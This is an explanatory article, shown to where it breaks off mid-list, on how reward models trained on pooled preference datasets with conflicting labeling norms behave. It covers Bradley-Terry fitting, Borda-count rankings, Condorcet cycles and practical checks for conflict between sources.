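# Pooling preference datasets with incompatible labeling norms under a single scalar reward

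## Preference datasets, labeling norms and how one score is fitted to them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to write responses that people like. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so developers fit the reward model to a large collection of such choices. Because collecting these choices is expensive, many teams pool datasets that others have published. Each dataset has its own labelers, instructions and kinds of prompt. The reward model must still give each response a single score, even though the labelers of one dataset may reward what the labelers of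 another penalize.

### From comparisons to scores

The basic unit of the data is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one is better. To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

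$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,a)$ is the score of response $a$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model gives one answer a score of 3 and another a score of 1. The gap is 2, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, since it depends only on the gap.

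Training starts from arbitrary scores and corrects them label by label. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the data. If the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second, the loss is 0.13 for a label favoring the first and 2.13 for a label favoring the second. Each label for the first answer contributes a gradient of size 0.12 (one minus the predicted probability of that label) that widens the gap, while each label for the second contributes one of size 0.88 that narrows it. These gradients cancel when 88 labels in 100 favor the first answer. The fitted gap therefore reflects how often labelers chose one answer over the other, but not their reasons or who they were.

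*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about labelers under which this formula holds. It assumes that every response has one true value and that each labeler judges by that value plus a personal bias. The difference between a labeler's biases toward two responses is random and follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a labeler with an unusual idea of quality just adds noise. That is reasonable for quirks that differ from person to person, but much less so when a whole group of labelers works from the same instructions, because the instructions then bias their judgments in the same direction on thousands of pairs.

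Sun and colleagues also stress that a typical response appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to predict a response's score from its text, because it can't estimate the score from repeated matches as one would for a chess player. In practice, developers take an existing language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. All the pairs train the same network, so what it learns from one dataset affects its scores on prompts from another.

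The scores go on to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the policy's average score. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain the penalty as a way to keep the scores relevant to the policy, because they may stop being relevant once it writes very different text.

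The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\eta}$ and then normalizes. If the starting model was equally likely to give either carpet answer, the trained policy gives the better one about 7 times as often when $\eta = 1$ and about 55 times as often when $\eta = 0.5$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\eta$, so the size of the score gaps matters as well as their direction. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the pairs in one step. This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same mixture of labels.

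### Six datasets and their norms

Here, a source is a dataset, or part of one, collected under a single procedure. Its labeling norm is the standard, written or unwritten, that its labelers use to decide which response is better. Outsiders often have to guess the norm because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, AI labs and their data vendors agree on detailed instructions that the public rarely sees.

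Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains two sources by this definition. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* response, so a trainer has to reverse those labels for a higher score to mean a better response. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and later found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. They also note that the two aims often conflict, since a response can be safe because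 it ignores what the person needs.

PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and safety, but its labelers judged both on the same pair of responses, so each of its roughly 30,000 expert comparisons has one preference for helpfulness and another for safety.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, labeled the UltraFeedback dataset. Four models answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instruction-following template in *UltraFeedback* (2023) runs from 1, for an irrelevant answer, to 5, for one that meets every requirement. Trainers make preference pairs by comparing the ratings. The labeling norm is therefore a written rubric as GPT-4 applies it, including GPT-4's known tendency to favor its own style of answer.

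HelpSteer3, from NVIDIA, has the most explicit norm of the six. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five people to grade each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and published 40,476 graded pairs along with the guidelines. Under these guidelines, overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, and annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two responses they consider tied. For code, annotators also checked whether the program had enough comments. Annotators agreed very closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but only after Wang and colleagues had kept the three closest grades for each pair and thrown out pairs with large disagreements.

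The last two datasets record the choices of volunteers. SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, takes questions from 18 Reddit forums and treats the comment that more users favored as the winner. Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for one or for a tie. By 2024 it had gathered more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models.

The labels give some idea of what such voters want. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured which features of a response go with winning in seven datasets, holding length constant. In Arena, refusing the user's request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Arena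 but hurt in HH-RLHF.

Datasets that use the same name for their goal may still follow different labeling norms. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a "helpfulness" dataset, and found that its accuracy dropped substantially on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The prompts and response styles also differ, so the norms may not account for the whole drop.

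### Pooling as ordinary practice

Dong and colleagues built RLHFlow, one of the best-documented public mixtures, from ten datasets totaling 848,965 preference pairs. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Dataset | Labeler | Pairs | Share of the pool | Mean length, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 40.1% | 280 / 211 |
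| UltraInteract (reasoning) | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 19.1% | 397 / 417 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 115,396 | 13.6% | 82 / 74 |
| SHP | Human | 93,301 | 11.0% | 174 / 89 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 5.9% | 428 / 401 |
| HelpSteer (a predecessor of HelpSteer3) | Human | 37,131 | 4.4% | 116 / 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human | 26,874 | 3.2% | 70 / 75 |
| Capybara | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 1.7% | 348 / 402 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 0.8% | 165 / 261 |
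| Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 2,418 | 0.3% | 277 / 265 |

About two thirds of the labels come from OpenAI models. Response lengths suggest that the datasets follow different labeling norms. In SHP, the winning response is on average almost twice as long as the losing one, while in OpenOrca it is more than a third shorter.

Each dataset's share of the training data depends heavily on how many pairs are made from each prompt. HH-RLHF supplies about 115,000 prompts with one pair each. UltraFeedback supplies about 64,000 prompts, but each has four responses, which make up to six pairs, and Dong and colleagues kept every pair whose ratings differed. Because the standard loss is an average over pairs, UltraFeedback gets roughly three times the weight of HH-RLHF with a little over half the prompts. This weighting probably doesn't reflect a judgment that GPT-4's norm should count three times as much.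 Dong and colleagues did remove about 10% of the data, including pairs with nearly equal ratings, but each training example contains only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and doesn't record the source. Training on these examples produces a single score, the pooled score.

More recent work also pools preference datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used 130,000 samples, mostly from UltraFeedback and Skywork Reward Preference 80K, which is itself a blend of datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined reward models including InternLM2-7B-Reward, whose developers trained it on more than 2.4 million human and AI-made pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) drew on four public sources, including Skywork and HelpSteer3, to train a reward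 model that writes out an evaluation before its verdict. The researchers had another language model re-judge each pair and discarded those where it contradicted the original label, so in effect they kept only labels that agreed with that model's norm.

### Scale, coverage and order

Not every difference between sources is a conflict. Imagine two restaurant critics whose opinions a newspaper wants to merge into one ranking.

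The mildest incompatibility is a scale difference, where two sources rank responses alike but differ in how noisy or decisive their labels are. Suppose two critics rank a town's restaurants identically, but one is often distracted. Shown the same two restaurants, the careful critic picks the better one 88% of the time and the distracted critic 73% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the restaurants' scores is 2 for the careful critic and 1 for the distracted critic, so doubling the distracted critic's gaps makes the two agree exactly. HelpSteer3 probably contains an example. Annotators from one vendor mostly graded responses "better" or "worse", while the ratings from a second vendor, which handled the multilingual prompts, clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but say the multilingual prompts may have been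 easier.

Two sources have a coverage difference when they label different kinds of prompts or responses, so their norms rarely apply to the same pair. For example, Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe prompts out of HelpSteer3, while PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on them. One score can satisfy both sources if the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but the model may wrongly apply what it learns from one kind to the other. In Community Alignment, another dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, responses that emphasized sustainability lost far more often, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to penalize such responses even when the user asks about sustainability.

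Two sources have an order conflict when they reliably choose opposite winners from the same pair, as when one restaurant critic reliably picks the lively place and the other the quiet one. The plainest conflicts are in PKU-SafeRLHF, in pairs where the response labeled more helpful is not the one labeled safer. Arena and HH-RLHF very probably conflict over refusals, but the evidence is indirect because Movva and colleagues compared patterns across datasets and did not have both groups label the same pairs.

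Rescaling cannot resolve a conflict between two sources that rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders. If one source implies a gap of +2 and the other a gap of −2, multiplying either by a positive number changes its size but not its sign. The same holds for any transformation that preserves a source's ranking. A negative multiplier would flip the sign, but it would also reverse that source's ranking of every pair on which the two had agreed. A single score must therefore match one source or fall between them. With equally many labels from each, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as for two responses that every labeler finds equally good.

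## What a single score learns when the sources disagree

Most prompts allow more than two kinds of response, so a compromise between sources on one pair of responses limits the compromises on the others. To determine the pooled score, one has to work out what the pooled labels look like and then which scores fit them best.

### An average of probabilities

Let source $s$ contribute $n_s(a,b)$ labels on the pair $(a,b)$, and let $p_s(a \succ b)$ be the chance that its labelers prefer $a$. With enough labels, the share of the pool that favors $a$ approaches

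$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\sum_s n_s(a,b)\, p_s(a \succ b)}{\sum_s n_s(a,b)}.$$

The win rate that a single score learns is the average of the sources' win rates, weighted by how many labels each source has. This differs from averaging their scores because the logistic function flattens at the extremes. Widening a score gap from 2 to 4 raises the win rate from 88% to 98%, while widening it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points.

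Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two responses equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. The gap from $a$ to $c$ is the gap from $a$ to $b$ plus the gap from $b$ to $c$, so one score can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly only if their log-odds add up in the same way. An average of Bradley-Terry sources generally doesn't meet this condition. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this with an example of two kinds of labeler, one scoring three responses 1, 2, 3 and the other scoring them 1, 2, 4. Both kinds rank the responses in the same order, but no single set of scores reproduces their pooled choices.

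The same thing happens with the careful and the distracted restaurant critic. Suppose the careful critic puts a gap of 2 between each restaurant and the next, and the distracted critic a gap of 1. When their labels are pooled equally, the log-odds are 1.42 for each neighboring pair. That implies 2.85 for the best restaurant against the worst, but the pooled figure is 2.61, so the fitted scores will be slightly off, though their order will be right. If every source ranks $a$ above $b$, then $a$ also does better than $b$ against any third option in every source, and averaging preserves that advantage as long as the sources keep the same proportions on every pair. A scale difference alone therefore makes the predicted probabilities somewhat less accurate, but the ranking is in doubt only when the sources disagree about the order.

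### A full answer, a partial answer and a refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pick a front-door lock. Response A gives full instructions, response B explains how such locks work but leaves out the technique, and response C refuses. Their scores are 3, 1 and −1 in a source labeled for helpfulness, and −3, 0 and 3 in a source labeled for safety. The labels in each source follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and both sources contribute the same number of labels on every pair.

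| Pair | Helpfulness source | Safety source | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 88.1% | 4.7% | 46.4% |
| B beats C | 88.1% | 4.7% | 46.4% |
| A beats C | 98.2% | 0.2% | 49.2% |

The first two rows each show a rate of 46.4%, which is −0.144 in log-odds. If a single score matched both rows, the log-odds of A beating C would be their sum, −0.288, or a rate of 42.9%. In the pool, A beats C 49.2% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three rows.

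Training converges to the best compromise scores, about −0.06 for A, 0 for B and 0.06 for C. With these scores, the reward model predicts 48.5% for the first two rows and 47.1% for the third. It would have learned almost the same scores from labelers who thought the three responses were equally good, or who chose at random. Yet anyone who knew which source a label came from could have guessed the label correctly at least 88% of the time.

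Even gaps this small can be harmful because policy training can magnify a small error in the scores, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, training with $\eta = 1$ barely changes the policy, which gives them 31%, 33% and 35% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\eta = 0.1$, it gives them 17%, 30% and 53% of the time. The policy now refuses more than half the time because of a difference of 0.12 between two scores. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe the limiting case with no penalty. When two groups favor different responses, the policy always gives the larger group's response, however small the margin, so a slight shift in group sizes can switch the policy completely to the other response.

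### The pooled score ranks by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which ranking the compromise produces. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the labeling norm. Its main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

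Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let $z$ be a response drawn at random from the candidates for a prompt, with a comparison of a response to itself counting as a tie. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The right side is the average win rate of response $y$ in the data, its Borda count. The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for it. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. In the lock example, A wins 46.4% of the time against B and 49.2% against C, an average of 47.8%. The fitted model gets both win rates wrong, predicting 48.5% and 47.1%, but its predictions have the same average. B's average is 50% and C's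 is 52.2%, so the model scores C highest, then B, then A.

The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry found it independently. All three assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the data, but the equation also holds when no such model did, which is what matters for pooling.

An example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how Borda count can differ from majority rule. Two people out of five prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Borda count gives an option one point for every comparison it wins, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first because nobody ranks it last, even though three of the five people like blue best.

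Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over strong support. A response that everyone finds passable can outrank one that many people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason language models can feel like a "safe average" even without explicit safety training. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three equally common kinds of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, though the margin is tiny, since a medium summary beats either alternative only about 50.3% of the time. The compromise does not always win. In the lock example, the partial answer never comes first, whatever the mixture.

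The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the response cannot implement Borda count in general. A large neural network is much more flexible, but its scores for different responses still depend on shared parameters. Real pools also lack the regular design the proof assumes, because sources seldom label the same pairs in the same proportions. Pooled training is therefore best understood as tending toward the Borda ranking, though the exact ranking will vary.

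### The size of each source

In the lock example, each source's preferences stay the same as the mixture changes, but the fitted ranking still reverses completely. The point at which it reverses depends on details most people would not think to check.

| Share of labels from the helpfulness source | A beats B (and B beats C) | A beats C | Fitted scores of A, B, C | Average of the sources' scores for A, B, C |
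|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.4% | 49.2% | −0.06, 0, 0.06 | 0, 0.50, 1.00 |
| 52% | 48.1% | 51.2% | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0.12, 0.52, 0.92 |
| 55% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 0.06, 0, −0.06 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 |
| 60% | 54.7% | 59.0% | 0.19, 0, −0.19 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| 65% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 0.31, 0, −0.31 | 0.90, 0.65, 0.40 |

Once helpfulness labels exceed 52.4% of the pool, the full instructions move from last place to first. Averaging the two sources' scores, weighted by the same shares, would instead keep the refusal first until helpfulness labels reached 60%. Between 52.4% and 60%, the pooled score and the average score rank the three responses in opposite orders.

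This happens because the logistic function flattens at large gaps. The gap between C and A is 6 in the safety source and 4 in the opposite direction in the helpfulness source. If the scores were averaged, the larger gap would count 1.5 times as much as the smaller one. In the labels, the higher-scoring response is preferred 99.8% of the time with a gap of 6 and 98.2% of the time with a gap of 4, so the two sources have nearly equal weight per label.

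In the row for 52%, most labels favor B over A, most favor C over B, and most favor A over C. This loop is called a Condorcet cycle, and in this example it exists whenever the helpfulness share is between 50.8% and 54.3%. Each source has a consistent ranking on its own, so the cycle comes entirely from pooling them.

Few developers consider how a source's share of the data will affect the learned rankings when they choose that share. If RLHFlow had kept one UltraFeedback pair per prompt instead of up to six, GPT-4's labeling norm would have had less weight relative to the others, which could in principle have reversed the ranking on pairs where the norms conflict.

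### Which responses the labelers saw

A response's Borda count is an average over its rivals, so it also depends on which rivals were in the data. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization, and stress that the dependence remains even with unlimited data. In the lock example, with a helpfulness share of 52% and one response of each kind, the refusal ranks first. Adding a paraphrase of the full instructions and a paraphrase of the refusal reduces partial answers from one third of the candidates to one fifth. The full instructions then rank first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

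To estimate how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political party, estimated each group's scores for the answer options, and computed the Borda ranking that pairwise comparisons would have produced. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These rates may not carry over to chatbot responses, but they suggest that most rankings are stable and that unstable ones are common enough to matter.

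In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the special case of near-duplicate responses, which is particularly relevant to language models because they often give the same answer in several wordings. They prove that adding close copies of existing responses can substantially change the scores that standard reward training produces, and they propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. In a pooled dataset, each source also brings responses from its own set of language models, so adding a source changes which responses are compared as well as who labels them.

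### Decisive and strategic labelers

A source's influence also depends on how consistently it applies its norm. In the equal pool, the refusal ranks first. If the helpfulness labelers always preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, their order and number of labels would stay the same. But in the whole pool, A would now beat B 52.4% of the time and C 50.1% of the time, so the full instructions would rank first. This could matter when a pool combines human labels with labels from an AI judge. If the judge applies its rubric more consistently than people apply theirs, it will have more influence per label, whether or not its rubric is better.

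Labelers can also gain influence by misreporting, which Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from a known property of Borda count. In the color example, if the three people who like blue best pretend to rank red last, red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Kim and colleagues prove that under Borda count, a group's share of the population does not usefully limit what it can gain this way. Paid annotators probably have little reason to misreport. Visitors to a public voting site might have more, and any false votes they cast would carry over into a pool that includes the site's data.

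### Pooled ranking and average utility

Many people would expect a pooled score to reflect how good a response is on average across labelers or norms. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this average the expected utility, where utility is the value of a response in a given hidden context. They prove that pooled training ranks responses correctly by expected utility if the deviation of each response's utility from its own average is independent of the other responses' deviations and follows the same distribution, with some mild conditions on its shape. Ordinary slips of attention might come close to meeting these conditions.

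Conflicting labeling norms make the scores deviate from their averages together, because one instruction sheet causes all the deviations. In the equal lock pool, A, B and C have average scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. When a label comes from the helpfulness source, A is 3 above its average, B is 0.5 above and C is 2 below. When it comes from the safety source, A is 3 below, B is 0.5 below and C is 2 above.

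A pooled score can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three responses. The first has a value of 10 for 60% of labelers and 0 for the rest, the second has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and the third has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and on every pair most labelers prefer the response with the higher average. The second response still gets the highest pooled score, because it wins 65% of its comparisons on average and the first wins only 60%.

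They also show that Borda count ignores how strongly labelers feel. For each hidden context, it replaces a response's utility with its percentile among all the responses, and then averages the percentiles. A response that some labelers consider disastrous therefore counts the same as one that is merely their least favorite. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of labelers prefer one response by 0.5 points, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5 points. About 56% of the labels favor the offensive response, though its average score is lower. A small safety source can be in the same position as that 10%. PKU-SafeRLHF supplies 3.2% of the pairs in RLHFlow, so on a pair that all the sources labeled in proportion to their size, it could move the win rate by at most 3.2 percentage points, however strongly its labelers felt. In practice, its share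 is probably much higher on the unsafe prompts it concentrates on.

Shirali and colleagues argue that the average of the scores is a better target, because preference labels reveal each group's scores only up to an added constant. A rule for combining the groups' scores must be a weighted sum (plus a constant) to give the same ranking whatever those added constants are. This excludes popular alternatives such as maximizing the score of the worst-off group. The natural choice is to weight each person equally.

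The argument is less convincing for labeling norms than for people. A Bradley-Terry score measures how consistently labelers choose one response over another. In the lock example, the safety source has larger gaps than the helpfulness source, which may mean that safety matters more on this prompt, or only that refusals are easy to recognize and its labelers rarely make mistakes. Averaging the scores treats the larger gaps as a sign of greater importance in either case. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous when a few labelers hold them. The 60% threshold in the example is therefore the result of one explicit rule, not necessarily the right answer, though pooling arrives at its 52.4% threshold through a rule that nobody chose.

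### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

A developer who prefers the average cannot recover it from the pooled file with a better algorithm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two responses, the first worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second is worth 3 to half the labelers and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. If labelers always pick the response they value more, both populations produce evenly split labels, so no method can tell from the labels which response has the higher average.

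That proof relies on labelers who never make mistakes, so their labels don't show how strong their preferences are. Bradley-Terry labelers choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two such annotators and unlimited data, the error in the estimated average scores can be arbitrarily large. Suppose both annotators prefer one response to another 67% of the time. The gap between the two responses' scores, averaged over the annotators, is then 0.69. If one annotator instead prefers the first response 97% of the time and the other 37%, the pooled labels still favor it 67% of the time, but the average gap is 1.41. As the two rates approach 100% and 33%, the average gap grows without limit while the pooled rate stays at 67%.

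Shirali and colleagues extend the result to every continuous model of how scores become choices, and to the ranking of the scores as well as their size. In one proof, they take any population of labelers, keep a tenth of it, multiply those labelers' scores by ten, and make everyone else indifferent. The average scores stay the same, but nine labels in ten become coin flips. Repeating this with larger factors brings the data arbitrarily close to pure coin flips, whatever the true average ranking was. So no algorithm with a fixed number of labels can beat chance by a guaranteed margin on every population.

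They also prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot determine from anonymous pairs how much the labelers' score gaps vary. This matters more in practice to someone deciding whether to pool datasets, because a 50-50 split could then mean either that labelers rate the two options about equally or that they rank them in opposite orders.

Knowing a little about who labeled what helps recover the average preference. If the data links two labels by the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much labelers vary and use this to correct direct preference optimization part of the way toward the average. If every type of labeler judges every pair, they can recover the best policy for the average score exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of an agreed choice equal the sum of the types' score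 gaps.

When types strongly conflict, the method discards most of the labels. In the lock example, the two sources would agree about A and C only 2% of the time, so the other 98% of the labels are lost. Within that 2%, they would choose A in 12% of cases, which is exactly the rate implied by the average gap of −1. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair with a disagreement. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This is practical for pooled preference datasets, since a developer who downloads ten datasets knows which source each label came from unless someone has merged the files without a column for it.

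### The case that ordinary training works well enough

Any theory of RLHF's failures has to explain how it has still produced useful chatbots from the labels of people who disagree. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that focuses on two standards from voting theory. Condorcet consistency requires that a response rank first if it beats every other in a majority vote. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority votes on all pairs form a ranking, the method return that ranking. Borda count can violate both, as the color example shows.

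They reply that labeling budgets rarely cover more than one opinion per comparison. They assume that one labeler judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs. Every observed win rate is then either 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda count is the number of comparisons it won. A response that won all its comparisons has the highest count and therefore gets the highest score. Under this assumption, reward training satisfies both standards.

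The theorem is correct, but when each pair has only one label, that label counts as the majority. The scores are guaranteed to respect the recorded labels, which may not match what most people think. In the example with five people and three colors, suppose one person, chosen at random for each pair, judges it. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other two with probability 0.6. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. Even with one label per pair, blue, the color most people like best, is less likely to come out on top than red, the Borda winner.

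The assumption also fits actual pools poorly. UltraFeedback, which has a single judge, comes closest. HH-RLHF mostly has one pair per prompt, so there is no ranking of several responses to get right, while HelpSteer3 and PKU-SafeRLHF have more than one label per pair. More importantly, a reward model generalizes across similar pairs. If thousands of prompts resemble the lock question, and the helpfulness source labeled half of them while the safety source labeled the rest, the network will probably learn from all of them one general way to score full instructions against refusals. So even when each pair has only one label, the model still averages the conflicting labels across similar pairs. It would not do so if it could identify a pair's source from the prompt.

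Both standards also give no guidance when the majorities form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. This result covers all the possible responses, so it does not mean that cycles affect most decisions. Still, the lock example produced a cycle with only two sources and three responses.

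Where several people have judged the same pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with a single majority label before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), and it meets both standards without assuming a single labeler. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already take majority votes this way. When the pooled sources have conflicting norms, however, this amounts to adopting the norm of the larger source. With a helpfulness share of 55%, the majority favors A over B, B over C and A over C, so the safety source's labels are all discarded. The ordinary pooled score kept the score gaps close to zero, but after the majority vote every label agrees with the same ranking, and only regularization or early stopping limits how large the gaps become.

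Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behavior "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. A simpler explanation may be that labelers do not seriously conflict on most pairs. Shirali and colleagues ran a relevant test using HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with artificial labels from three types of reader who prefer long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled, anonymous labels agreed with the true average score on 89.6% of test pairs, even though the three types were designed to disagree. One trained only on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. But the types differed only in the length they preferred, and the preferences for long and short text were similarly strong, so they partly cancelled out. We can infer little from this result about pooling a helpfulness source with a safety source when they disagree on a dangerous request.

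## Checking the datasets for conflict before training

Once datasets are pooled without recording the source of each label, an even split between two responses can mean that labelers were indifferent or that their norms conflict, so a developer has to look for conflict before pooling. Some checks take an afternoon and need no new labels. The most reliable check is to have people label the same pairs under every norm, but it is also the most expensive. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, because they show which kinds of prompt are worth relabeling.

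### Instructions and simple statistics

The labeling instructions, if published, are the obvious place to start. The most important clauses cover refusals, length, and which aim takes priority when two conflict. If one dataset's instructions call for rewarding refusals and another's call for penalizing them, there is little need for statistics to detect the conflict.

Datasets with identical annotator instructions can still cover different preferences, and reading the instructions won't reveal the difference. Movva and colleagues point out that annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of conversations about values, received the same instruction. But PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values. PRISM's labels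 can therefore show whether people want a substantive answer about abortion, while Community Alignment's labels show which content people prefer.

If nobody wrote down a source's labeling norm, the developer can use the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) to derive written principles from the labels. These principles are only guesses at the norm, but they give the developer something specific to test.

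The next step is to compute simple statistics with a short script, such as how often the longer response wins. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred responses in HH-RLHF are only about 2.9 words longer than rejected ones on average. The gap is far larger in the SHP pairs that Dong and colleagues put into RLHFlow. This may be because the Reddit users behind SHP value detail more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, or because the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair come from closely related models and may rarely differ much in length. It is fairer to compare how often the longer response wins only among pairs whose lengths clearly differ.

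Two sources can also agree on length but conflict on something else, such as safety. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to be rated worse on safety-critical criteria. A second source could favor long answers just as much but also favor safer ones.

Movva and colleagues extended this kind of count to many features at once. For 10,000 pairs per dataset, a language model marked which response showed more of each feature, such as joking. A regression controlling for length then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred. If the effect is positive in one dataset and negative in another, the norms may conflict, but different prompts could also explain the result. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for such effects more narrowly, within clusters of similar data, and keeps only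 those with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed three measurements for comparing datasets and tried them on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Arena votes:

- **Scale:** how much accuracy improves as the training set grows. PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most from each doubling.
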